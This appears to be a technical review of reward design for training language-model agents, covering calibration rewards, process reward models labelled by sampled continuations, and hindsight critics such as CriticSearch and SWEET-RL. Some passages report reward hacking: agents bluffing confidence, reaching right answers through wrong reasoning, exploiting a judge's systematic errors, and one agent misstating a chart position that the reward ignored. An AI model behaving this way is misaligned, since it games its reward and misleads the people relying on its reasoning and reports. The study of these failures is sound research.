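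In a second experiment, on mathematics, the combined reward cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 and left accuracy almost unchanged (72.7% against 72.9%). A short warm-up on examples of reasoning about uncertainty lowered the error further, to 0.08. But on other subjects the warmed-up model was right only 43.8% of the time, down from 47.8% before any training.

Most of the improvement seems to come from the reward itself. When Damani and colleagues merely told the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the combined reward had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis. A developer could also leave the agent unchanged and train a second model to predict when it is right. The better of two such predictors came fairly close, with an error of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on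 the other datasets, but this approach requires running two large models.

Later work has had mixed results. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and adds the confidence that the model expresses during its reasoning. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports training Qwen3-14B on trivia questions with a similar reward. Over 437 training steps, the model's average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93, while its accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does occasionally, and this model may rarely have stated low confidence. The researchers did little tuning and conclude only that calibration did not emerge easily in their setting.

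### Unlucky answers and the price of asking

Even with the combined reward, the judge marks down a sound answer that turns out to be wrong. An agent that accurately states 60% confidence scores 0.84 when it is right and −0.36 when it is wrong. A bluffer who gives the same answer with complete certainty scores 1 or −1. The bluffer therefore has a 60% chance of scoring higher on any single question, but over many questions the accurate agent averages 0.36 and the bluffer 0.20.

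An agent's stated confidence of 60% has to be judged across different questions. Damani and colleagues note that an answer, once given, is either right or wrong, and that the 60% reflects the predictor's limited information or computing power. If an agent keeps practising on one question with a missing paragraph, it gets the highest reward by giving the reference answer with a confidence of 1, so it would learn to be certain of something its evidence doesn't support.

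The combined reward can also distort an agent's choice between guessing and asking. In the fork example, left is correct with probability 0.7. Suppose that asking now reduces the reward by 0.4. Under the plain reward for the final result, guessing earns 0.7 on average and asking earns 0.6, so the agent should guess. Under the combined reward, guessing earns only 0.7² = 0.49, so the agent asks. The proof by Damani and colleagues covers the choice of an answer and a confidence, but not the decision of when to stop looking for information. A developer could correct for this by scoring confidence separately.

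### Questions that the evidence cannot settle

Neither remedy checks whether the agent had reason to be unsure. An agent that misses a decisive fact in its prompt and reports low confidence will score well for calibration, even though a better reader would have known the answer. The answer key in *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) records whether the available evidence settles the question.

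The test uses 16 scoring systems from medicine. One of them, CHADS₂, estimates the risk of stroke in patients with an irregular heartbeat called atrial fibrillation. It gives two points for an earlier stroke and one each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over. A total of 2 or more means high risk. A patient who has had a stroke is therefore at high risk regardless of the other factors. If another patient has high blood pressure, no other known risk factor and no diabetes test, the total could be 1 or 2, so the record doesn't show whether the risk is high.

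In general, the judge works out the lowest and highest totals that the known facts allow. If both fall on the same side of the threshold, the agent should decide. Otherwise, the correct answer is "Unable to determine". The answer key therefore depends only on what the agent could read, and an agent cannot earn full marks by abstaining from everything.

Watanabe and colleagues gave 94 such cases to eight language models and tested each model only on the scoring systems that it could explain correctly. With complete information, the models were nearly always right. When facts were missing but the case was still decidable, GPT-5.2 was right 85% of the time. It identified undecidable cases only 11% of the time, or 57% if told to reason step by step. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 93% on the decidable cases and 57% on the undecidable ones with the basic prompt.

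Telling the models to abstain when uncertain improved their results on undecidable cases but often worsened them on decidable ones. When Llama 4 Maverick was already reasoning step by step, adding this instruction raised its score from 73% to 86% on undecidable cases but lowered it from 81% to 62% on decidable ones. Across models and prompts, better results on one kind of case tended to go with worse results on the other. This would be expected if the prompts mostly changed how often a model abstained and did less to help it distinguish the cases where it should.

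Of the 125 errors made during step-by-step reasoning, 102 came from filling a gap with a plausible value and then deciding as if it were a fact. Whether that is a mistake depends on the confidence threshold for answering. If the untested patient has a 20% chance of diabetes, "not high risk" is 80% likely to be right. Under the scheme of Kalai and colleagues, an agent should give that answer at a threshold of 0.75 and abstain at 0.9. ClinDet-Bench accepts a verdict only if it holds for every possible value of the missing fact, so it marks "not high risk" wrong at any threshold. That rule suits a question about what the record proves, but a doctor who has to treat the patient tonight may need the most likely answer.

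## Judging reasoning steps by whether they led to the right answer

Process-based feedback rewards each step of a solution on its own merits, while outcome-based feedback rewards only the final result. Process-based feedback should be fairer, because a sound step keeps its reward even if a later mistake makes the answer wrong. But a common automatic method judges each step by how often it leads to the reference answer, so its step-by-step feedback still depends on the outcome.

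### Two comparisons in mathematics

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems with whole-number answers. The most outcome-based agent wrote 96 solutions to each problem and trained on those with the right final answer. The most process-based agent learned to imitate solutions written by people. They gave wrong final answers about equally often, 23.5% and 22.3% of the time respectively.

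Their reasoning differed more. Among solutions with correct answers, human raters found at least one wrong step in 19.8% of the outcome-trained agent's and 11.4% of the imitator's. In one solution, the outcome-trained agent reasoned that "there are 2 days in a day" and still got the right number of face masks. These figures are rough because they rest on 200 problems per agent and the raters often disagreed.

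Uesato and colleagues also trained an outcome reward model, which predicts whether a solution's final answer is right, and a process reward model, which predicts whether the steps so far are right. The outcome reward model's predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time, more often than they matched the final-answer labels it was trained on (77%). They suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier than computing the answer, so the model learned to check steps. They warn that this may not hold in other fields, because in problems like these wrong reasoning seldom reaches the right answer.

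Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, repeated the comparison with GPT-4 models and MATH, a harder set of problems. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. Each judge then picked the best of many solutions to each test problem. The process reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 MATH problems. On recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, it was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

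The two judges had been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which only the labels differed, using their large process reward model instead of humans to provide them. Training on step labels again produced the better judge, probably because step labels show where a solution went wrong, while a judge trained on final answers has to infer this. Lightman and colleagues used their judges only to select solutions, not to train an agent.

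In both studies, the people who labelled steps could see the correct answer. Uesato and colleagues showed them the reference solution. They also defined a major mistake partly by its consequences, as a step that the agent would have to undo to reach the correct solution. Lightman and colleagues showed labellers the correct final answer but withheld reference solutions to avoid favouring one path. They mostly chose solutions that looked convincing but had wrong final answers, so only 14.2% of the labelled solutions ended correctly. A labeller who first compared a solution's final answer with the correct one would therefore usually know that the solution contained a mistake before reading any steps. This inference is valid in mathematics, but it could still lead a labeller to blame a sound step. Neither study had a group of labellers who worked without the answer, so nobody knows how often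 this happened.

### Labels from sampled continuations

Human step labels are expensive. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with a calculation, defining the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To label a step, they gave the problem and the solution up to that step to a language model called the completer, which finished the solution *N* times. A program compared each final answer with the reference. The step then received one of two labels:

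hard label = 1 if at least one continuation reaches the reference answer, otherwise 0

soft label = continuations that reach the reference answer / *N*

Wang and colleagues used eight continuations per step and labelled about 440,000 solutions this way. A process reward model trained on these labels receives information about the reference answer only through them.

The labels can be wrong. Suppose the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are not divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The answer is 266. One solution begins by counting 500 multiples of 2, 333 of 3 and 200 of 5, and notes that some numbers have been counted more than once. This step is correct, but the completer is weak and mishandles the overlaps in all eight continuations, so the step's hard and soft labels are both 0.

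Another solution begins by claiming that exactly 4/15 of the numbers qualify. This is false, because the pattern repeats every 30 numbers and 1,000 is not a multiple of 30. The continuations multiply 1,000 by 4/15 and get 266.67. Six round this to 267, and two drop the decimals and get 266, the correct answer, by luck. The false step therefore gets a hard label of 1 and a soft label of 0.25, scoring higher than the correct step on both.

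Sampling more continuations doesn't solve the problem. If the completer reaches the answer from a given step with probability *p*, the hard label is 1 with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Suppose *p* is 5% for the correct step and 25% for the false one:

| Continuations | Correct step labelled wrong | False step labelled right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 25% |
| 4 | 81% | 68% |
| 8 | 66% | 90% |
| 32 | 19% | over 99% |

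Sampling more continuations makes the correct step likely to pass, but it also makes the false step almost certain to pass. The soft labels settle at 0.05 for the correct step and 0.25 for the false one, so the false step scores higher. These labels are a biased measure of correctness, and sampling more continuations doesn't remove the bias.

Wang and colleagues checked 160 steps from GSM8K by hand. With four continuations per step from a 70-billion-parameter completer, 86% of the hard labels were right. Accuracy fell as they added more continuations, which they attributed to wrong steps being labelled correct. Sampling continuations was still more accurate than comparing each step with the steps of reference solutions. With a 13-billion-parameter model, sampling was right 85.0% of the time and comparison 75.6%.

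A Llama 2 model wrote 256 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, and the judge trained on these labels picked one solution per problem. Its picks were correct 44.5% of the time, compared with 40.4% for an outcome reward model and 39.4% for a majority vote. Reinforcement learning with the judge's step scores raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, while an outcome reward model raised it to 31.3%. The judge also picked better solutions than one trained on the human labels of Lightman and colleagues. Wang and colleagues attribute this to having four times as much training data, drawn from solutions more like the ones the judge had to rank.

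### What the Qwen team found

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger trial of the same method by the Qwen team at Alibaba, with less encouraging results. The team labelled 860,000 solutions using sampled continuations, then had a language model, Qwen2.5-72B, label the steps of the same solutions directly. It trained separate process reward models on these two sets of labels, on the human labels from Lightman and colleagues, and on the public Math-Shepherd labels.

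The test was *ProcessBench* (2024), a set of 3,400 solutions in which a judge must find the first wrong step or report that there is none. The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of a judge's accuracy on solutions with an error and on solutions without one. GSM8K is the easiest of the test's four parts, and OlympiadBench is one of the two hardest.

| Source of the step labels | F1, average of four parts | GSM8K: first error found (%) | GSM8K: sound solutions accepted (%) | OlympiadBench: first error found (%) | OlympiadBench: sound solutions accepted (%) |
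|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations (Math-Shepherd labels) | 28.9 | 46.4 | 95.9 | 7.4 | 93.8 |
| Continuations (Qwen's labels) | 40.1 | 62.3 | 91.2 | 12.7 | 41.3 |
| Language-model judge | 46.5 | 44.0 | 99.0 | 24.7 | 97.1 |
| People | 56.5 | 53.1 | 95.3 | 35.7 | 87.3 |

The sound solutions from OlympiadBench are the best evidence here on whether such judges mark down good reasoning. The judge trained on Qwen's sampled labels wrongly found an error in 58.7% of them. Labels from a language-model judge on the same training solutions cut this rate to 2.9%. The judge trained on the Math-Shepherd labels instead accepted nearly everything and missed most of the errors. Labels from continuations can therefore make a judge too harsh or too lenient.

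On GSM8K, Qwen's sampled labels gave the highest F1 of the four, presumably because the completer usually solves an easy problem when it starts from a correct step. There were fewer human labels, and they covered different solutions, so only the comparison between the sampled labels and the language model's labels uses the same solutions.

Zhang and colleagues then combined the two automatic methods, keeping a solution only if the sampled continuations and the language-model judge agreed on where the first error was. This left about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A judge trained on these found errors far better than one trained on all the sampled labels, and about as well as one trained on the language model's labels for the full set. The team used the same filter to build its final process reward models, which scored 73.5 (7 billion parameters) and 78.3 (72 billion). GPT-4o, prompted as a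 judge, scored 61.9, and the reasoning model o1-mini scored 87.9.

The filter discards solutions on which the language model and the completer disagree, without determining which judgment was correct. If the language model had approved the count of multiples in the example above and the completer had failed eight times to reach the right answer from it, the filter would have dropped the solution from the training data. This avoids a false label, but it may also leave the judge with few examples of correct steps that are hard to continue from.

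When Zhang and colleagues had the judges choose the best of eight solutions, the ranking reversed. The chosen answer was right 65.9% of the time with Qwen's sampled labels, 65.3% with the language model's and 64.9% with the human ones. These differences are small, and a plain majority vote beat all three at 66.2%. But the reversal makes sense because this test counts only final answers, so a judge loses a point when it rejects a flawed solution that happens to reach the right answer.

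On hard problems, solutions often reach the right answer despite a wrong step. In *ProcessBench*, 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions with correct final answers contain a wrong step, compared with 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, both sets of competition problems. On flawed solutions with correct answers, the judge trained on Math-Shepherd labels found the error only 3.8% of the time, compared with 38.2% for the judge trained on human labels and 53.9% for Qwen's final 7-billion-parameter model. Developers who tune a judge by its choice of final answers may therefore lead it to judge outcomes instead of steps. Zhang and colleagues found signs of this in four published process reward models, which gave their lowest score to the last step, where the answer usually appears, in more than 40% of responses.

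### Correctness or future success

Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to confusing a step's correctness with the chance of reaching the right answer from that point on. A process reward model is supposed to assess correctness, but sampled continuations measure that chance. In reinforcement learning, a model that predicts this chance is called a value function, or critic, and training compares the reward an agent actually gets with the critic's prediction.

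The value of a step, unlike its correctness, depends on the completer that continues from it. According to *SCAN* (2025), a judge trained on sampled labels learns the potential of the completer. In the fork-in-the-road example, suppose the completer asks for directions but ignores the reply and always goes left. Asking then earns 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 on average, while going left without asking earns 0.7. Labels from this completer would teach an agent not to ask, even though an agent that asked and followed the reply would earn 0.9.

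*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes both errors from the counting example: wrong steps are labelled right when the completer later corrects itself, and correct steps are labelled wrong when it later makes a mistake. Its method tries to detect the self-corrections and adjust the labels. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that steps labelled right based on very few successful continuations affect training like wrong steps mislabelled as right.

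Zhang and colleagues' judges got worse when they required more than one success in eight for a step to pass, although the previous finding might suggest a stricter threshold. The two findings are compatible because a step with one success may be false and lucky, or correct and difficult, and no threshold can separate these cases.

One could also define a step's correctness by the outcome. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) notes that earlier work never formally defined step correctness, and counts a step as correct if at least one correct solution contains it. Under this definition, the completer's eight failures don't prove the count of multiples wrong, since a better solver could finish from there. But the definition also assumes that a solution with a wrong step always ends in a wrong answer, and in *ProcessBench*, about half of the Omni-MATH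 solutions with correct answers contain a wrong step.

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, defend future success as the right thing to reward. Training aims at correct final answers, they argue, and an agent may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to discover one. What they object to is rewarding the value itself, because a poor step taken from a promising position can still have a higher value than a good step from a bad one. They reward the change:

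progress = success rate after the step − success rate before the step

The success rate here belongs to a second model, the prover, and not to the agent. Using the agent's own success rate would add nothing, since reinforcement learning on final answers already compares each step with the agent's average. A prover that is too weak fails from everywhere, and one that is too strong succeeds from everywhere, so in both cases progress is close to zero. The best prover is one that succeeds after the agent's good steps and fails after its bad ones. Each step then earns

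score = agent's success rate after the step + *α* × prover's progress

where *α* sets the weight of the second term. Setlur and colleagues tested this with Gemma 2 models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Compared with outcome reward models, their judges improved accuracy by more than 8% when guiding a search for solutions and by more than 6% when used in reinforcement learning, which also needed five to six times fewer samples.

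In the counting problem, which step gets the credit depends on the prover. A weak prover might succeed 10% of the time from the question alone, 5% after the correct step and 25% after the false one. The correct step would then get −0.05 and the false one +0.15. A better prover might succeed 60%, 90% and 40% of the time, so the correct step would get +0.30 and the false one −0.20.

Keeping the agent's own success rate in the score limits the damage a poor prover can do. If the prover ignores directions at the fork but the agent follows them, asking for them lowers the prover's success from 0.7 to 0.6. Asking then scores 0.9 − 0.1*α* and going left scores 0.7, so the agent still learns to ask as long as *α* is below 2.

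Setlur and colleagues' argument is convincing for tasks where the final answer can be checked and is all that matters. But they measured their gains in final answers, so these do not establish that the reasoning became sounder. Uesato and colleagues similarly say that outcome-based feedback suits tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success, and that process-based feedback suits the rest. A tutoring program, for instance, can't teach a pupil with a solution that is right by luck. *VeriGate* (2026) also warns that agents rewarded directly with any learned step score can learn to exploit the judge's systematic mistakes without reasoning any better.

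### Step judges without the reference answer

A language model can check a step directly, without being told the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues gave the judge they used for labelling only the problem and the solution to be checked. They instructed it to verify or recalculate each paragraph and to stop at the first error.

While an agent is solving a problem, the judge in *PRISM* (2026) similarly reads the problem, the numbered steps and the proposed answer, and scores each step 1, 0 or −1. It marks down steps after an error only if they depend on that error, whereas Uesato and colleagues counted every step after the first major mistake as wrong. It can also give the final answer a 0, which means the answer may be right but the judge cannot verify it.

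A judge without the reference answer has almost the same information as the agent, because in mathematics both see the same problem. The judge also sees the later steps, but it has no independent evidence of whether they led to the right answer. It must therefore be able to do the mathematics itself. Yan and colleagues found that judges of whole answers make many more mistakes without the reference.

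*ScalePRM* (2025) removes the reference answer from the training of the judge as well, and uses more computation for verification instead. Its process reward models read a problem and a solution and mark each step correct or incorrect. One version first writes out a reason for each verdict.

TIPS, the method in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), trains a judge to reason through a solution and then predict whether the final answer is right. Reinforcement learning rewards the judge only for a correct prediction. The judge gets better at checking steps even though nobody labels them, which resembles what Uesato and colleagues saw in their outcome reward model. The judge doesn't need the reference when it scores a solution, but its training rewards still depend on known outcomes. A 2026 survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*,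 makes the general point that a learned judge can enrich a target without changing where that target came from.

Direct supervision of steps still works better for finding errors. In September 2026, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* compared several process reward models on *ProcessBench*. Qwen's model from January 2025, trained on labels that passed the agreement filter, was still the strongest overall, and a judge trained on pseudo-labels did very poorly.

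## A critic that knows the answer, in training search agents

Web searches are harder to judge than steps in a mathematical solution, which are right or wrong whatever comes after them, because a well-chosen query can return nothing useful and a careless one can find the right page. In *CriticSearch*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained search agents with a judge that grades every search after the run is over, when it has the results of each search and the correct answer. This judge, which they call a retrospective critic, is a language model prompted to give verdicts, unlike the value functions that are also called critics.

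### From marks to reward

The agent receives a question, such as when the college that Willie Fritz coached from 2014 to 2015 was founded. It writes some reasoning and a query, reads three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and can do this up to four times before it answers. The critic then reads the question, the whole trajectory and the reference answer, and marks each search Good (1) or Bad (0). The critic is frozen, meaning that it doesn't change during training. Its marks become credit for the searches:

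search credit = mark / (number of Good marks in the run + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero when every search is Bad. If a run has two Good searches, each gets a mark of 1/2. Bad searches get 0, and the final answer gets no mark.

A program separately scores the final answer. If the agent kept to the required format, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0.2. Without the format, they earn 0.8 and 0. The agent attempts each question five times, and every step of an attempt receives the same answer credit:

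answer credit = (score − average of the five scores) / standard deviation of the five scores

total credit = *α* × search credit + (1 − *α*) × answer credit

Training makes a search more likely if its total credit is positive and less likely if it is negative. Zhang and colleagues tried weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 for *α*, and 0.25 worked best. Suppose two of the five attempts are right and all five keep to the format. At this weight, a search then gets the following total credit:

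| Critic's mark | In a run with a right answer | In a run with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Good (the only one in the run) | 1.17 | −0.36 |
| Bad | 0.92 | −0.61 |

The final answer still matters most. Training encourages a search marked Bad in a successful run and discourages one marked Good in a failed run, though the critic's mark weakens the effect. But if all five attempts get the same score, the answer credit disappears and the agent learns only from the critic's marks.

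### What the critic adds

Zhang and colleagues trained the 3- and 7-billion-parameter base versions of Qwen2.5 on HotpotQA, and the instruction-tuned version of the same size served as the critic. They tested the agents on four sets of questions that each require several facts to answer. The scores below are average exact match, the percentage of answers identical to the reference. Of the two earlier methods, Search-R1 rewards only final answers, and StepSearch also rewards individual searches, using specially prepared reference data.

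| Training method | 3B agent | 7B agent |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1-base | 19.4 | 35.5 |
| StepSearch (better of two versions) | 29.6 | 36.2 |
| CriticSearch without the critic | 31.0 | 35.3 |
| CriticSearch | 34.3 | 38.4 |

The third row is the best comparison, and it shows that the critic adds about three points for either agent. Most of the 3B agent's 15-point lead over Search-R1-base must therefore come from other differences in training. The critic may help partly by keeping training stable, because training on final answers alone collapsed after about 400 of the planned 800 steps.

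When Zhang and colleagues hid the reference answer from the critic, the 7B agent scored 36.6, lower than with the reference but still higher than when trained on final answers alone. More than three quarters of the drop came from one test set, Bamboogle, where the score fell from 47.2 to 41.6. On HotpotQA the agent did slightly better without the reference (44.9 against 44.2). Using a larger critic also lowered the Bamboogle score, to 40.8, while raising scores on the other three test sets, so the value of the reference answer in this experiment is quite uncertain. Even without the reference, the critic had more information than the agent had when it acted, because the critic could read everything the agent found later.

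### What "Good" means

Under the critic's prompt, a search is good if it "contributes to the final answer or provides partially useful information". It is bad if it repeats an earlier search, returns redundant information, "points to the wrong search direction", or brings back wrong information because the query was unclear. A Good search is therefore one that turned out to be useful. None of the rules concerns whether the query was reasonable given what the agent knew when it wrote it. (The printed prompt has a slot for the trajectory but none for the reference answer, although the paper's formulas and diagrams supply both.)

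Suppose the question is when the architect of a small town's library died. The agent takes an obvious first step and searches for the library's name and the word "architect", but the article it finds doesn't name the architect. It then searches for architects who worked in the town, finds one whose article lists the library, and reads that he died in 1931, which is the reference answer. Because the first search contributed nothing to that answer, a critic that knows where the answer was could easily call it the wrong direction. It would probably give the first search a 0 and the second a 1. A more lenient critic might count the first search as partially useful because it ruled out the library article. If that article had named the architect, the same search would have received a 1.

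*CRISP* (2026) uses a stricter prompt, which counts a step as critical only if it belongs to the minimal chain of evidence for the final answer. A step that only helps the agent plan its next search does not count. *OASES* (2026) scores each search by how much easier the question has become to answer, and gives a search that brings back misleading passages a negative reward rather than a 0.

One of the runs that Zhang and colleagues print contains a sensible search of this kind. The question is which rock band was formed in Oxford and reached number 5 in the UK charts, and the reference answer is Supergrass. The agent's first search returned a passage that called Radiohead the most notable Oxford act and also mentioned Supergrass. The agent checked Radiohead, found that the band came from nearby Abingdon, and then checked Supergrass. Starting with Radiohead was reasonable on that passage,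 but it looks like a wrong turn to anyone who knows the answer. The printed run doesn't include the critic's marks. (The agent went on to claim that Supergrass reached number 5 with "Alright", although the passage it had just read put that single's peak at number two. The final answer was right, so the answer reward ignored this.)

### An error nobody counted

Zhang and colleagues compared several judges with human marks on 20 trajectories, but did not measure how often their critic marks down a sensible search. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the human marks about 80% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B, the critic in the main 7B experiment, agreed about as well as an estimate made by sampling ten continuations of each search. The method that agreed least gave every search in a trajectory the same mark, based on the trajectory's final result. Hiding the reference answer moderately lowered the critic's agreement,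 but the critic still agreed with the human marks more often than this method did.

Twelve evaluators gave the human marks. Zhang and colleagues recorded the evaluators' age, gender, education and experience with AI, but do not report whether the evaluators saw the reference answer or the later searches. If they did, they may have faulted the same unlucky searches as the critic. Detecting that error would require evaluators who read each run only up to the query they were marking.

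Much of this error is probably noise, because a kind of query that usually finds something will usually be marked Good. Unlike the judge of first steps at the fork in the road, the marks also don't train the agent to guess instead of searching, because answering at once earns no search credit either.

But the critic is biased against searches that are valuable only to someone who doesn't yet know the answer, such as checking a fact in a second source. When the sources agree, the second repeats the first, so the check counts as Bad under the rule against redundant information.

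The answer credit limits the damage. In the case above, with two of five attempts right, training can still favour a search that the critic always marks Bad over one that is always the only Good search in its run. At an *α* of 0.25, this happens if the Bad search is more likely to lead to a right answer by more than about 16 percentage points. At 0.5 the difference would have to be 49 points, and at 0.75 no difference would be enough. This may be one reason why the lowest weight worked best.

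### Learning what a question is worth

*From Reasoning to Agentic*, a 2026 survey of credit assignment, calls CriticSearch closely related to the earlier method SWEET-RL (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). Both give the reference solution to a critic that scores individual turns. But the SWEET-RL critic learns to score turns from the outcomes of runs, while the CriticSearch critic follows a written definition of Good.

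The agent in SWEET-RL writes Python functions for a simulated user. It starts from a vague description, has up to ten rounds of conversation, and succeeds if its function passes ten hidden tests. The user is a language model that can see the reference code and answers questions briefly. To train the critic, Zhou and colleagues took pairs of past runs at the same task, one with a better result than the other, and minimized

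loss = −log σ( *β* × [ sum of turn scores in the better run − sum of turn scores in the worse run ] )

The critic reads the reference code while scoring each turn. A question gets a high score if runs that contain it tend to end well, even though the critic already has the answer. In one example, the critic gave the higher score to a message that helped the agent find out that the returned list could contain duplicates.

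The agent then wrote 16 candidate messages for each turn, and the critic ranked them. Direct preference optimization trained the agent to prefer a message from the top half to one from the bottom half. Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on 22.4% of tasks before training and 40.4% after. Applying the same kind of optimization to whole runs, without a critic, gave a success rate of 34.4%. Using a critic that couldn't see the reference code gave only 31.2%, so the method depended on this privileged information. The trained agent asked several questions before it wrote any code, whereas untrained models tended to start coding too early.

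Zhou and colleagues also tried a setup closer to CriticSearch, in which a language model was only prompted to compare messages, with the reference code in view. Using it to choose the agent's messages improved results a little, but the length and format of the messages easily skewed its choices.

They also prove that a critic's extra information leaves the average training signal unchanged if its scores are exact for an agent that cannot see the reference. But the proof covers numerical scores, and SWEET-RL trains on rankings, which discard the size of the differences between scores. At the fork, even an exact critic would rank a lucky guess above asking. Lucky guesses are much rarer in the programming tasks, where Llama-3.1-8B passed all the tests only 6.9% of the time when it had to answer without asking questions, so a useful question should usually rank above a guess.

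### Restricting the critic

In *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Wang, Xi and colleagues (2026) observe that many searches in failed runs are reasonable but find nothing because the collection lacks the information or the search engine can't retrieve it. They therefore ignore the judge's marks on failed runs and give every search in a failed run the same credit. In successful runs, a search gets extra credit if it found new relevant evidence and the agent reasoned correctly. The first library search would still get less credit than the second, but its credit would still be positive.

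This raised Qwen3-8B's score on 400 hard questions to 31.4, from 29.9 with a reward for final answers alone. The gain is small, and the experiment doesn't show how much of it came from ignoring the marks on failed runs.

*Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the judge to selecting a part of the run that seems important. New continuations from that point determine the credit. A judge with hindsight bias could choose the wrong part, but it couldn't directly give a low score to a sound decision.

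Other researchers show the judge the whole run but tell it to ignore part of what it sees. In *BiCAA* (2026), a judge that checks for repeated searches is told to assess each search using only the question and the history before that search. In *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026), the rubric judge is told not to try to infer whether the run succeeded. Fischhoff's readers could barely follow such an instruction, so it would be worth testing whether these judges can.

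Training the critic alongside the agent doesn't remove the problem either. In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show their critic the run's score and reward it when its criticism helps the agent do better on another attempt at the same task. If the task is to find an object in a house, the critic could earn a high reward by naming the cupboard where the object turned out to be, even if the agent was right to look elsewhere first.

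A critic can be much less useful to a search agent without the reference answer. *HindSearch* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a judge that reads each failed search run together with the reference answer and writes a sentence or two on what the agent should have done. The 3-billion-parameter agent averaged 39.4 over seven test sets, but only 34.7 when the judge didn't have the answer, compared with 33.6 for Search-R1. Liu and colleagues note that the judge also gave less specific advice without the answer, which accounts for some of the difference. When the judge has the answer, its advice can contain it. They consider this a minor concern because the agent improved as much on unfamiliar test sets as on the two it had trained for.

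Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Corrected Actions*, found a similar loss with customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. Their critic explains each mistake and proposes a better action, and it normally sees the reference actions and scoring criteria. Hiding these from the critic lowered the trained agents' success rate by 7.5 percentage points on average. Of the three agents, the one that was weakest before training lost 12.4 points, and the strongest lost 2.6.

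## The reference solution as a baseline and as a teacher

CriticSearch adds its critic's marks to the reward, so the critic's mistakes also affect what the agent learns. A developer can use a reference solution more cautiously by giving it to a value function that only predicts the reward. Training then subtracts this prediction from the reward the agent receives. Under one condition, this subtraction leaves the agent's objective unchanged, however much information the value function has.

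Self-distillation shows the same solution to a copy of the agent and trains the agent to match the copy word by word. This does change the training goal, and researchers found in 2026 that it can make a model worse at mathematics even when every solution the model learns from is correct.

### Subtracting a prediction

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Let *h* be the history, meaning everything the agent has read and written so far. Let *y* be the next token and *p*(*y* | *h*) the probability that the agent writes it. For each token, training changes the agent's parameters in proportion to

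(reward − *b*) × ∇ log *p*(*y* | *h*)

The second factor is a gradient, the direction in which the parameters must move to make the token more likely. The baseline *b* is a prediction of the reward, and the agent changes only when the result differs from that prediction. Without a baseline, a reward of 1 would reinforce every token of a correct solution, even on a problem that the agent always solves.

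The baseline alters individual updates but not their average. To check this, take the part of the update that contains *b* and average it over all the tokens that the agent could write next:

∑ *p*(*y* | *h*) × *b* × ∇ log *p*(*y* | *h*) = *b* × ∑ ∇*p*(*y* | *h*) = *b* × ∇1 = 0

The prediction *b* is the same whichever token comes next, so it moves outside the sum. The gradient of log *p* is ∇*p* divided by *p*, so *p* cancels. That leaves the gradient of the sum of the probabilities, which is zero because they always add up to 1.

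Suppose an agent starts a solution with method A 25% of the time and method B 75% of the time, and a single parameter θ sets the probability of A to σ(θ). The gradient of the log-probability of the chosen method is 0.75 after A and −0.25 after B. The average gradient is 0.25 × 0.75 − 0.75 × 0.25 = 0, and multiplying both gradients by the same baseline doesn't change that.

Suppose the critic also sees some extra information *z*, so that its prediction depends on both *h* and *z*. The proof still works if *z* is independent of *y* given *h*, meaning that *z* gives someone who already knows the history no further clue to which token the agent will write next. A fixed reference answer meets this condition because it existed before the run began and the agent picks each token using only the history.

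The run's own result fails the test because it depends on the token. A critic given the result could predict the reward perfectly, so the reward minus the baseline would be zero for every token and the agent would learn nothing. Later search results and a judge's comments on the finished run fail for the same reason.

Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, apply this condition to language models and point out that it is sufficient but not necessary. For example, if an agent makes five attempts at a problem and the baseline is their average score, the baseline includes each attempt's own score. This only shrinks every credit to four fifths of what it would be if the baseline were the average of the other four attempts, so the agent still learns the same thing.

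The guarantee holds only on average, so a sound step can still get a negative credit in a single run. Suppose an agent halfway through a Sudoku has a 50% chance of finishing it, then writes a wrong digit and fails. An accurate critic that sees the solved grid predicts 0.5 before the wrong digit and 0 after it, so the wrong digit gets −0.5 and everything after it gets 0. The correct digits before it also get negative credits in this run, but the positive credits they get in successful runs outweigh these.

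A critic without the solved grid might fail to detect the wrong digit and keep predicting 0.5. Every later move, even a sensible one, would then get a penalty of 0.5. These penalties cancel out over many runs, because any other move at the same point would have received the same penalty. But they make each update noisier, and the solved grid helps the agent only by removing this noise.

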